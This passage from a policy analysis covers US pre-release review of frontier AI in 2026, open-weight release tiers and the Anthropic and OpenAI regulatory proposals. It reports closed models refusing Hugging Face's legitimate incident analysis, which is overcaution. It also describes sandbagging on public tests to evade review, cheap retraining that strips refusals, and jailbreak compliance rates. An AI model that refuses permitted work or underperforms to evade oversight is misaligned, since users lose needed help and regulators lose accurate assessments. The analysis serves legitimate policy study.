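The agencies' 60 days ended on 1 August. Two days later, a White House official told Axios that the framework had been complete by the deadline (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went over the final version with invited companies, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the government did not intend to publish it.

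Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from unnamed people at those meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), they said that a covered model is a closed one with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but that the framework doesn't clearly define either. This description seems broader than the order's, which mentions only cyber capabilities. The framework excludes open-weight models. During the government's 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment, few employees can use it, and detailed logs record who does. Officials from several agencies take part in the review, and they encouraged companies to submit nearly final models.

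The request for a nearly finished model makes the results more useful, because a later checkpoint can be stronger than the one tested, as AISI found with Mythos Preview. But a company that complies has less time to fix whatever the reviewers find.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that attendees could not scan or photograph the document, so even participating companies have been relying largely on memory. The article also found no process in the framework for telling the public about incidents involving unreleased models, although the July break-in at Hugging Face was such an incident.

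The review has continued under these terms. Altman said in September that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra, and he called the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the companies nor the government has to publish the results or disclose that a review took place. As of early December, the government appears not to have published the framework or announced a replacement.

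### The September accord and Clayton's task force

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a White House accord on "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI. The accord is voluntary and concerns how companies control their models internally. Trump has called it "morally binding".

The companies are SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. At a meeting on 3 December they agreed on dates for carrying out the accord, according to a White House statement cited in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026, each is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date. None of these milestones requires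 a company to wait for approval before releasing a model, so the accord adds to the August framework but does not replace it.

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the Super Intelligence Force, the task force responsible for the government's side. It adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period that ends on 12 February 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Clayton will help run a working group on the accord. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, will build a system through which companies warn the government of breaches and other incidents. The task force also asked the president's science advisers for a report on risks. It did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

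Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the charter tells the group to recommend improvements within existing legal powers. Officials said it would leave companies mainly responsible for managing risks. Michael's reporting system could fill part of the gap in the August framework, though the reports would go to the government and not necessarily to the public. None of the tasks reported so far is to take over the pre-release review.

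### How much needs to be secret

Keeping the benchmark's tasks secret is easy to justify. A developer that knew them could train a model to fail those tasks while keeping the underlying skill, which would lower the model's score without making it less dangerous. A foreign government could learn from them which attacks American agencies fear most. Even De Mooy (2026), in the critical article *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, accepts that some technical detail should stay classified.

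These reasons apply much less to the framework, which sets out procedure. Publishing a deadline or a route of appeal would not help anyone train a model or attack a power grid. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. When Axios asked about this, the White House official replied that the government did not have to broadcast something to everyone just because it was unclassified. That is true, but it is not a security reason for withholding the framework.

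The most immediate problem for developers is that they cannot tell in advance whether a model will be covered. With a compute floor, a company can check its own records. Under the order, it has to ask, and a company that officials never briefed may not know enough to ask. Semafor reports industry concern that such firms will not opt in. Secrecy would then keep their models out of the review.

The order also provides no appeal. De Mooy argues that a developer cannot meaningfully contest a decision it does not understand, and that even drug makers and exporters get reasons and a way to challenge them. Anthropic's experience in June supports her argument. The company disputed the technical finding but had no written account of the government's concern, so it had to reconstruct the case from a report it believed the government had relied on.

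Unequal treatment is harder to establish. Commerce withdrew Fable 5 over a demonstration that GPT-5.5 could also produce, according to Anthropic's tests, yet GPT-5.5 stayed on the market. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Defense Department's attempt to label the company a supply chain risk. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of Trump, thinks this history leaves little reason to trust officials to use their discretion in secret, though it accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. OpenAI's next model also faced a restriction, though a milder one, and Fable 5 was already public when the report about it arrived. Because the facts differ, these two cases cannot show favouritism, but officials cannot show that they were even-handed without written reasons.

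Access for partners raises the same difficulty. De Mooy reports that roughly 100 organisations have been approved and that there are no published criteria for approval. A bank left off the list might have to wait weeks for a tool that its competitor already uses to repair software, and it could not find out why it was left off.

### A public screen with classified tests behind it

De Mooy proposes to publish a screening value and keep the tests behind it classified. Any developer whose model exceeded the value would know to expect a review. The government would then use secret tasks to decide whether the model was dangerous enough to restrict.

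For decades, export rules have let companies work out their obligations from published technical measures while the government kept its methods of assessment secret. For encryption, the government published key lengths in bits, and a software company knew the key length from its own design. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys an attacker has to try, so key length is a fair measure of how hard a code is to break by brute force. For computer chips, the rules use published performance figures such as processing speed.

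No number works as well for AI as key length does for encryption. Developers know a model's training compute early, as they do a key length, but it is a much weaker indicator of danger. A published capability, such as carrying out a whole network attack without help, indicates danger more directly, but two honest developers could test the same model differently and disagree about whether it has that capability.

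Another weakness of a screen is that the secret tests apply only to the models it selects. A developer could avoid them by stopping training just below a compute threshold or by training its model to do badly on the public task. De Mooy would therefore combine the screen with dangerous-capability tests, checks for significant changes after training, incident reports and a power to update the criteria. A power like the European Commission's to designate models below its compute floor would also be useful, but in a voluntary system the government could only ask a developer to submit a model that the screen had missed.

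Even an imperfect screen would be an improvement, as long as exceeding it led only to a test. A developer with a harmless model would lose some time but would know why. The rest of De Mooy's proposal covers what happens after that.

| Question | Order and reported framework | De Mooy's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Which models are covered? | Secret threshold; key terms reportedly undefined | Public screen and published categories of capability |
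| How long can a review last? | Up to 30 days; no stated rule for when time runs out | Fixed maximum, then release unless officials invoke a legal power |
| Who gets early access? | Developer and government choose together | Published criteria |
| Can a developer challenge the result? | No right under the order | Written reasons and an appeal to another authority |
| What does the public learn? | Nothing required | Yearly statistics and prompt notice of restrictions |

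The second row could have the largest commercial effect. Suppose Larch's developer submits the model on 1 March and the NSA takes three weeks to decide that it is covered. The 30 days end on 31 March if they run from submission, or on 21 April if they run from the decision.

### Whether a voluntary review works as a licence

The strongest argument for taking the word "voluntary" seriously is that the United States does not license AI models in the legal sense, which would mean forbidding their release without permission. The order expressly disclaims a permit requirement. Just Security argues that the order could not have created one, because it cites no statute that would allow it and courts would quickly block it. A developer who releases a model without review breaks no rule in the order. On this view, the suspension of Fable 5 was a separate emergency measure that lasted less than three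 weeks, and OpenAI simply agreed to a request.

Others argue that review is mandatory in practice because of what a developer can expect if it refuses. In June, Commerce showed that it could in effect take a model off the market within hours, without giving detailed reasons. That power comes from export law, so neither the order's disclaimer nor doubts about its legal basis limit it. Two weeks later, OpenAI accepted a delay it did not want. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". On the day of OpenAI's preview, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the programme a de facto involuntary licensing regime. Critics of regulation such as Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute agree on this point with the Center for American Progress, which wants more regulation.

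A developer deciding whether to submit a model for review must weigh the delay against the risk of a shutdown after launch. If it thinks a shutdown would cost five times as much as a month's delay, submitting is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of a shutdown by more than 20 percentage points. Nobody outside government knows how much protection a review gives. Officials helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, but the directive still came three days afterward. The threat of a shutdown is most serious for a company with many foreign users and no way to check nationality. A company that could check reliably might have kept serving Americans.

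The second argument is more convincing for the few American companies that sell closed frontier models worldwide. They have good reason to ask first and wait for an answer, as both companies in the June cases did. The review has much less influence over anyone else. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) cites a source who said that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that China does not care about that. The extent of compliance among American companies is unknown, since a company that declined a review would not have to disclose it.

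The arrangement could also become formal. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* observes that the order disclaims licensing but creates a government benchmark for determining when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, which is what a mandatory system would need most. Congress, where several bills on frontier AI are pending, could attach legal duties to that benchmark. Anthropic has said it would support giving the government power to block unsafe releases, as long as a statute made the process transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

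## Release tiers for models with downloadable weights

The American review reportedly leaves out models whose weights anyone can download. A check before release matters most for those models, because the developer cannot correct a mistake afterwards.

### What publication changes

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the control that hosting allows, and it cannot reverse the decision. If it later finds a fault, it can only offer a corrected version and hope that people install it. A developer that starts with a closed model can still publish the weights later.

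Retraining can remove a model's refusals cheaply, because they come from a late and fairly shallow round of training. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites a 2023 experiment that removed them from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that further training on ordinary, harmless data can also weaken a model's safeguards, so users can do this by accident. Separate filters are even easier to remove, because whoever runs the weights can leave them out.

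Size gives some protection, since the largest models need expensive hardware and skilled staff to run and retrain. But once a capable team has removed the safeguards, it can publish the altered version for people who could not have made it themselves.

Some safeguards can still work after a model's weights are published. Developers can filter hazardous documents out of the training data so that the model never learns a dangerous subject and attackers have no hidden knowledge to recover. Tse and colleagues consider this one of the most durable defences available, though it fails when a user supplies the missing documents. Attempts to remove knowledge after training have worked less well. Researchers have broken leading methods by retraining a model on as few as ten unrelated examples.

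### Testing the model that others could make

A capability threshold for an open model has to apply to the most dangerous version someone could make from its weights. Tse and colleagues conclude that an open model should count as crossing a misuse threshold at a lower measured capability than a hosted one.

Testers estimate the worst case by modifying the model as an attacker might. They train a copy to stop refusing requests, train it further in the dangerous subject, and run the usual capability tests on it. They then compare its scores with those of models already available.

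Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in 2025, its researchers adapted versions of the model for biological and cyber misuse and compared them with other open and closed models. Even these versions did worse than OpenAI's closed o3, which the company had rated below High capability in both areas. This was a good reason to publish, although OpenAI both designed the tests and judged the results. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), written while OpenAI was still delaying the release over safety concerns, described the delay as a possible precedent for structured testing of open models, but noted that the delay was voluntary and had no outside oversight.

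How much such a test shows depends on how hard the testers try. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Thinking Machines, an American developer that publishes its weights, reports that it retrained its models Inkling and Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests. It found that they gave no new uplift on weapons or hacking tasks compared with existing open models. But training a model to comply mainly brings out what it already knows, while OpenAI's study also looked at what an attacker could teach it.

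### Three proposals for tiers

Özcan and colleagues, MAIAM, and Tse and colleagues each propose a range of release levels to replace the choice between open and closed. The proposals differ most in who assigns a model to a level.

| Proposal | Levels | Main evidence | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Özcan and colleagues | Open download; download for verified researchers; use in a sandbox; no release | Tests against specific threats | Developers, using thresholds from AI safety institutes |
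| MAIAM | Learning; exploration; frontier | Capability, autonomy, field of use, purpose and safety record | Independent public bodies |
| Tse and colleagues | Green; yellow; red | Worst-case retraining, audits with full access, comparison with existing models | Mainly developers |

Özcan and colleagues do not number their levels or set values for them. They expect most models to remain open. If a model exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, the developer could let credentialed researchers download it, much as UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to medical data. Alternatively, researchers could use the model in a sandbox without receiving the weights. Government safety institutes would write the thresholds and tests, with help from biologists, chemists and security agencies. If nobody can show that a model is safe to release in any of these ways, the developer should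 not release it.

The Centre for Future Generations, the Brussels think tank behind this proposal, has also suggested that some weights might in future go only to verified users. A single leak would turn such a restricted release into an open one. Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about two weeks they were circulating publicly. A sandbox avoids this problem because users don't download the weights.

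MAIAM has the most explicit procedure. An assessor places a system in one of three tiers on each of four scales, and the highest result applies:

- Capability depends on training compute, benchmarks and, above all, tests for dangerous abilities.
- Autonomy runs from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources or change its own deployment. Levels 3 and 4 push a system towards the top tier.
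- Field of use raises the tier for areas such as biological design and critical infrastructure.
- Usage and safety covers the system's declared purpose, its test results, its past incidents and whether its safeguards survive hostile retraining.

Tier 1 models would normally have open weights, Tier 2 models might be open or restricted depending on their capability, and the public could not download Tier 3 models. Suppose a company offers a homework tutor that falls in Tier 1 for purpose and field of use and Tier 2 for capability. If the tutor can also act on outside systems for long periods without supervision, it is at autonomy level 3, which could put it in Tier 3 even though the company calls it educational.

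If someone shows that a system's safeguards can be removed, the safeguards rule gives the system the narrowest access in its tier, or moves it up a tier until the developer supplies better evidence. Almost every open model has removable safeguards, so a literal reading could push harmless teaching models out of the tier designed for them. A regulator would have to limit the rule to models that are dangerous without their safeguards.

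MAIAM proposes that national safety institutes assign the tiers and that an international standards body publish the criteria. This would stop developers from grading their own models, but it depends on institutions that mostly lack such powers today.

Tse and colleagues wrote their framework for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open models. They put a model in the green zone if both the model and the versions others might make from it pose broadly acceptable risk, and the developer can then publish the weights. A yellow model gets a staged or restricted release, for example to vetted researchers or through an API while testing continues. If a model crosses a red line, such as one for biological or cyber harm, the developer suspends the release and reassesses it.

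A developer chooses the zone by weighing the model's risks against society's ability to cope with them. The risks depend on where people could deploy the model, who might misuse it, and what it can do at worst. Society's ability to cope depends partly on how well it secures its software and screens orders for synthetic DNA, so the same weights could become safe enough to publish after defences improve. But published weights reach every country at once, including those with the weakest defences, so good preparation in the developer's own country is not enough. Because the developer must combine all these factors in an overall judgement, two careful developers could easily put the same model in different zones.

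### What developers have tried

Developers have tried parts of these schemes, but always under rules they set themselves. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026, citing dual-use risks. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened API access, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues present this release as an example of their framework. Because Z.AI co-wrote the framework, the example shows that a commercial developer can follow such a sequence, but not that an independent assessor would have made the same decision.

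Thinking Machines published Inkling's weights at launch in July. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the company held back Inkling-Small's weights until it had finished testing. Four outside organisations tested Inkling before its release for general misuse, harm to vulnerable users, dangerous technical abilities and loss of control.

Thinking Machines also describes a useful stage between API access and open weights. Its Tinker service lets customers retrain a model that stays on the company's servers. Customers could do more harm than with ordinary API access because they can change the model's behaviour, but the company can still monitor them and revoke access. The company admits it has not settled what evidence should move a model from one stage to the next.

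MAIAM reports no trial, and no public body yet assigns open models to tiers in the way it proposes.

### Marginal risk and its limits

Thinking Machines judged Inkling mainly by how much risk it would add beyond that posed by open models attackers can already download. OpenAI's competitor clause rests on the same marginal-risk argument.

This reasoning is sound for a single release if the new model is no more dangerous than the old ones after retraining, and no easier or cheaper to misuse. Thinking Machines therefore also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and audio, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities more accessible.

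Comparing open models with closed ones can be misleading. Suppose a hosted model can write advanced software attacks, but its filters block nearly all requests for them. An open model with the same skill would be no more capable, but it would be the first that attackers could use freely. Tse and colleagues include proprietary models in their baseline and recommend lighter checks for releases well below the closed frontier. That becomes risky as the frontier advances, because a model well below it in 2027 could still be better at hacking than anything available in early 2026.

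Even with a fair comparison, small increases accumulate. Suppose a rule lets a developer publish weights if they add no more than 10% to the risk from models already public. Each release that follows the rule can still raise the baseline for the next. After eight releases at the limit, the total risk has more than doubled (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.1), and after twenty-five it is almost eleven times the original. Open models can also help build their successors. Thinking Machines used data generated by Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, in the final training phase of its model Inkling.

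A baseline fixed at one date, like the 2021 baseline in OpenAI's biological threshold, shows how much risk has accumulated since then. But used alone, it would eventually block models that add nothing to what people can already download. A regulator could use marginal risk to decide on a single release and a fixed baseline to decide when society needs stronger defences or a stricter rule. Tse and colleagues similarly recommend regular reviews of whether the cumulative trend calls for a different release threshold.

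### How far open models lag

The lag between closed and open models determines how long a dangerous ability stays behind a developer's safeguards. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones on its general capability index by an average of four months and 8 points, which is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's estimate using an earlier set of models was three months, so the newer figure is not evidence that open models are steadily catching up.

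The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites AISI's estimate that the best Chinese open models are four to seven months behind in hacking, down from six to ten months in 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a lag of six to seven months in October 2026 and listed GLM-5.3 as the strongest open model.

If a lag of four to seven months applied to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, a downloadable model with similar hacking skills would appear between January and April 2027. This projection is rough, because developers of open models might decide not to publish such a model, and OpenAI's restrictions make Astra's advanced hacking abilities harder to copy through distillation. Benchmarks can also make open models look closer to the frontier than they are on difficult real work. Still, defenders who rely on the head start from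 staged release should plan for it to last months rather than years.

### The July letter and Amodei's reply

These questions became a public dispute in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), this open model was nearly as capable as the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese labs accused of copying American ones.

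Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter published on 24 July, urged policymakers to avoid premature restrictions. The 25 companies and organisations that first signed it included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mistral and Hugging Face. Microsoft's later copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), listed more than 270 signatories by 3 August, including Google, OpenAI, Amazon and SpaceX, but Anthropic did not sign.

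The letter argues that open weights let universities and small companies build on advanced models without paying frontier prices or depending on one supplier. It accepts that nobody can easily trace or reverse modified versions, but adds that closed models can also fail, in ways outsiders cannot see, and that a few closed providers would become single points of failure. Outside researchers can examine open models and help fix their faults.

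The signatories' best evidence came from the break-in at Hugging Face that same month. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial closed models, which refused on security grounds. The company finished the analysis with an open model, which the Manhattan Institute identifies as the Chinese GLM-5.2. Filters meant to stop attackers had hindered the victim's emergency response. Anthropic's verification programme now permits incident response for approved users, but it aims to decide on applications within two days, which is too slow for a company that applies during an attack.

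In a reply published by Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using them would protect companies like his from competition but would not stop criminals or foreign governments. He wants all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to undergo mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

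The letter assumes that wide access helps defenders at least as much as attackers, which is plausible for software, where a defender can find a flaw and patch it. Amodei's strongest point is about biology, where he worries that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while making and distributing a vaccine would take years. In that case, wide access would help attackers more than defenders.

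The two positions overlap more than the dispute suggested. The letter supports rigorous evaluation, and Amodei agrees that open weights widen access and strengthen competition. They disagree about when restrictions should start. The letter calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", but a developer cannot withdraw an open model once it has caused such harm. That is a reason to test the most capable models before publication. But if a model failed a mandatory test and its developer could not make it safe, the developer would probably be banned from publishing the weights, so open-weight companies have good reason to ask who would run the tests and what the pass mark would be.

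Both sides also have money at stake. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies run models, while Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models. But OpenAI signed the letter, so business interests do not fully explain the positions.

### When the weights come from abroad

A country can set release tiers for its own developers, but its citizens can download models from anywhere. The Manhattan Institute cites Hugging Face figures showing that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on the platform between February 2025 and February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American models. A strict American rule could increase the Chinese share without reducing the number of dangerous models in circulation.

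Some Chinese models have also had weaker safeguards. In 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used common methods of bypassing its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Open weights alone do not explain all such differences, since OpenAI's gpt-oss, which also has open weights, resisted hijacking attempts at least as well as every DeepSeek model in the same study. A determined attacker could remove the refusals from gpt-oss or the DeepSeek models, so better safeguards mainly protect ordinary users and deter less skilled attackers.

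Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to respond once a model's weights have been released. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of building it by distilling Anthropic's Fable model. Sanctions might punish the company and deter others, but they would not remove copies already downloaded. Amodei would instead restrict sales of powerful chips to China and act against large-scale distillation. Those measures could slow the next model, but they would not control one that already exists. He recognises that testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because it is also at risk.

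China could restrict open releases for its own reasons. Özcan and colleagues noted in 2025 that Beijing might come to see them as contrary to its strategic interests, and in October 2026 China proposed export controls. If the final rules restricted the publication of advanced weights, new Chinese models might stop appearing on foreign platforms. Foreign companies that had built products on Chinese models would lose access to future versions but could keep using the old ones.

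### Scheduled releases in return for legal protection

The Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, favours competing with Chinese open models over trying to keep them out. American labs want an antitrust safe harbour, which would let them cooperate against security threats and distillation without breaking competition law. The institute would require any lab that used this protection to publish capable open versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

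American open releases are voluntary and irregular, so a company choosing a model to build on cannot count on a successor. A release schedule would address this disadvantage. With public weights, many hosting firms can also offer the same model and compete on price.

The Manhattan Institute accepts that the published models must be strong enough to beat Chinese ones, safe enough to release, and no threat to the labs' intellectual property. It thinks the range of models that meet all three conditions is narrow. Epoch AI's estimate that the best open models are four months behind the frontier supports this view. If the estimate is right, a lab that publishes a model six months after launch will usually be offering something weaker than what people can already download. Yet in December 2026, a six-month-old Anthropic model would be Mythos 5, whose hacking abilities the company still reserves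 for approved users.

A lab might solve this by publishing a version without the dangerous abilities. Thinking Machines considers this promising for biology, where much of the hazardous knowledge comes from particular documents that a developer can leave out of the training data. Tse and colleagues also describe work on separating abilities into modules that a developer could withhold at release, though researchers have shown this only at small scale. Hacking ability would be harder to remove because it draws on many of the same skills as ordinary programming, which is one of the main reasons companies want these models.

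## Where developers disagree on the thresholds

Several bills on frontier AI are before Congress, and the companies they would regulate have written their own proposals. The most specific come from Anthropic and OpenAI. The two companies disagree about which models to test, whether the government should be able to stop a release, and how to limit work on unreleased models.

### The proposals

On 2 June 2026 OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint for a federal law. Khan (2026) reprints the text and examines it provision by provision in a commentary of the same title for the Institute for Security and Technology. On 10 June Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework, which it summarises in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. By early November Anthropic had turned the framework into a draft bill and shared it with members of Congress, according to *Anthropic Proposes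 Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a note by the law firm Baker Botts.

Both companies went further on 30 November. Amodei (2026) outlined five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A few hours later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published the memo *People must remain in control of the future*.

| Proposal | Who is covered | When the rules bite | Who evaluates | Government's power |
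|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI blueprint, June | The most capable models; no figure | Before public release | The federal testing centre CAISI, plus certified private assessors | Can test and recommend, but not block |
| Anthropic framework, June | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI R&D | Mainly at deployment | At least one independent evaluator | Can block or deter deployment |
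| Anthropic draft bill, autumn | Apparently the same developers | When release or use poses a near-term catastrophic risk | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Commerce can ask a federal judge to halt a model |
| Amodei's principles, 30 November | Frontier developers | Before training, internal use and release | Independent testers and evaluators embedded in the company | Can block unsafe models |
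| OpenAI memo, 30 November | Frontier developers, through shared standards | Before progress past each capability threshold | Left open | Left open |

Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted a bill on catastrophic AI risks.

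The other large companies have committed to less. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes the proposals from Google, Microsoft and xAI as less detailed than Amodei's, with fewer explicit limits. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia signed the July letter on open weights, asking for protections tied to demonstrated harms.

### Compute, or a measure of the model itself

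Anthropic would use training compute to decide which models need tests. OpenAI specifies no quantity in its blueprint, and in its November memo it prefers to measure the model itself.

Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* gives a good factual reason to doubt compute thresholds. Reasoning training, the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to work through problems, has added more capability per operation than pre-training. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1 probably needed less than a tenth as much compute for this training as GPT-4o needed for pre-training. Epoch AI found that developers were increasing reasoning compute about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, reasoning training that started with a tenth of the compute used for pre-training would catch up in roughly four to seven months.

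Growth that fast cannot last, because it would soon need more chips than any developer has. But if reasoning training keeps its advantage, two models with the same total compute can differ greatly in ability, depending on how much of it their developers used for reasoning training. A developer could stay below a compute floor and still build a model far more capable than those lawmakers had in mind.

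The damage to Anthropic's position is limited, because its framework uses compute only as a filter. The filter will miss some capable models, but whether the government may block a model still depends on what the model can do.

OpenAI's alternative is perplexity, combined with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is calculated from p, the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

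perplexity = exp(average of −ln p)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. Perplexity has an advantage over compute for selecting models because better algorithms and data lower it, so a model trained efficiently on few operations would still reach the threshold. Developer C from the earlier example, which distilled its model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, could fall below a compute floor and still meet a perplexity threshold. But nobody can measure perplexity before training starts, whereas C could calculate its compute when it booked the chips.

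Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that perplexity is also hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that relies on TechCrunch.

The first problem arises partly because developers split text into tokens differently. Suppose one model divides a passage into 1,000 tokens and has a perplexity of 8, while another divides it into 1,500 tokens and has a perplexity of 4. Both models predicted the passage equally well, even though the second has half the perplexity. They gave the whole passage the same probability, because 8¹⁰⁰⁰ equals 4¹⁵⁰⁰. A regulator could fix this by choosing the text and measuring per character. It would also have to run the test itself, since OpenAI's published values come from internal code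 that outsiders cannot check.

The second problem is harder to fix. Epoch AI found that total compute is misleading when it comes to reasoning, so replacing compute with perplexity would leave the same gap. A regulator could use compute as an early screen and perplexity as a later check for efficient models that the screen missed, but it would also need to test directly for dangerous abilities.

Developers seem far from agreeing on any common measure. OpenAI called for shared measurements on 21 September in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, and Altman has taken employees through three proposals the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon learn how hard it is to get all the frontier developers to agree.

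### Where the floor sits and whom it spares

Anthropic's compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is the same as the EU's and a tenth of California's. By itself, it would cover many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 foundation models will exceed it by the end of 2028. Anthropic's financial test excludes most of the smaller developers of these models. Khan counts roughly five frontier laboratories today.

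Compared with California's law, the lower floor mainly adds rich companies with mid-sized models. Under the spending condition, a laboratory that spends $3 billion a year and sells nothing would also have to comply in full, whereas California's revenue test would put it in the lighter category.

The three developers from the earlier example show how much depends on how the thresholds are defined. A used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, earns $20 billion and spends $8 billion on R&D. B used 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, earns $50 million and spends $200 million on R&D. C used 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, earns $2 billion and spends $1.2 billion on R&D.

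| Developer | Anthropic's framework | OpenAI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| A | Covered | Almost certainly covered |
| B | Exempt, because its revenue and spending are too low | Depends on how Congress defines the most capable models |
| C | Exempt at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP; covered if private synthetic data brings the total to 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Depends on the same definition |

A's costs would rise under either proposal. California already requires A to publish a safety framework and assess its risks. Anthropic's proposal would add an outside evaluator, public risk reports and a security programme that protects the whole development environment against outsiders and employees. The government could also block one of A's products.

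Anthropic's framework would not change B's costs, though B would still have its duties in Europe. C could go from no new duties to all of them because of one line in the counting rules. C can easily afford them, so the uncertainty may be a bigger problem for it than the expense.

Like the company test described earlier, Anthropic's framework would miss B even if B's model were the dangerous one. The argument for accepting that risk is that good evaluators are scarce and most dangerous abilities should appear first at companies like A. Congress could reduce the risk by creating a power to designate individual models, like the European Commission's, but this would give small developers less certainty. Neither company's proposal appears to include such a power.

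OpenAI's vaguer wording could either cover B or exempt it. The blueprint also calls for thresholds for when a new version of a model needs retesting, but doesn't define those either. Khan objects that nobody can tell whether the proposal protects small companies until someone specifies the threshold and decides who pays for compliance.

### Stopping a release or only testing it

Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would test the most capable models and their safeguards before release and could recommend changes, but the developer would make the final decision. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response, and it would remain liable for severe harm. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

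This arrangement has benefits beyond letting a company keep control of its products. It avoids putting one official between a company and the public, which Khan accepts is a legitimate liberal aim. A deadline also prevents the government from blocking a model by ignoring it. The 18 days of export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show that officials can stop a release without giving detailed reasons.

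Anthropic nevertheless wants the government to be able to block releases. Amodei compares frontier models to aeroplanes in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay with the same title as the company's summary. The Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe aircraft, and he thinks the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails its tests. Khan gives the best reason for this, which is that disclosure doesn't stop a developer from releasing a model an evaluator warned against, and liability applies only after a biological attack has happened.

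The deadline further weakens OpenAI's proposal. Suppose CAISI has two teams that each take a month to test a model, for a total of 24 models a year. If developers submit 36, a third of them reach the public untested. The check therefore fails most often when new models arrive fastest. Khan suggests a limited extension when CAISI is late, or funding that grows with the number of models. An earlier House discussion draft from Obernolte and Trahan implied about $100 million a year for CAISI. Khan expects scarce experts and classified computing facilities to strain that budget more than the cost of running the tests.

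Officials with the power to block a model could use it against companies they dislike. Amodei's essay calls for protection against political favouritism, and the draft bill would provide some by allowing only the Commerce Department to seek a halt, which a federal judge in Washington, D.C., would have to order. The bill would bar every other agency from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use.

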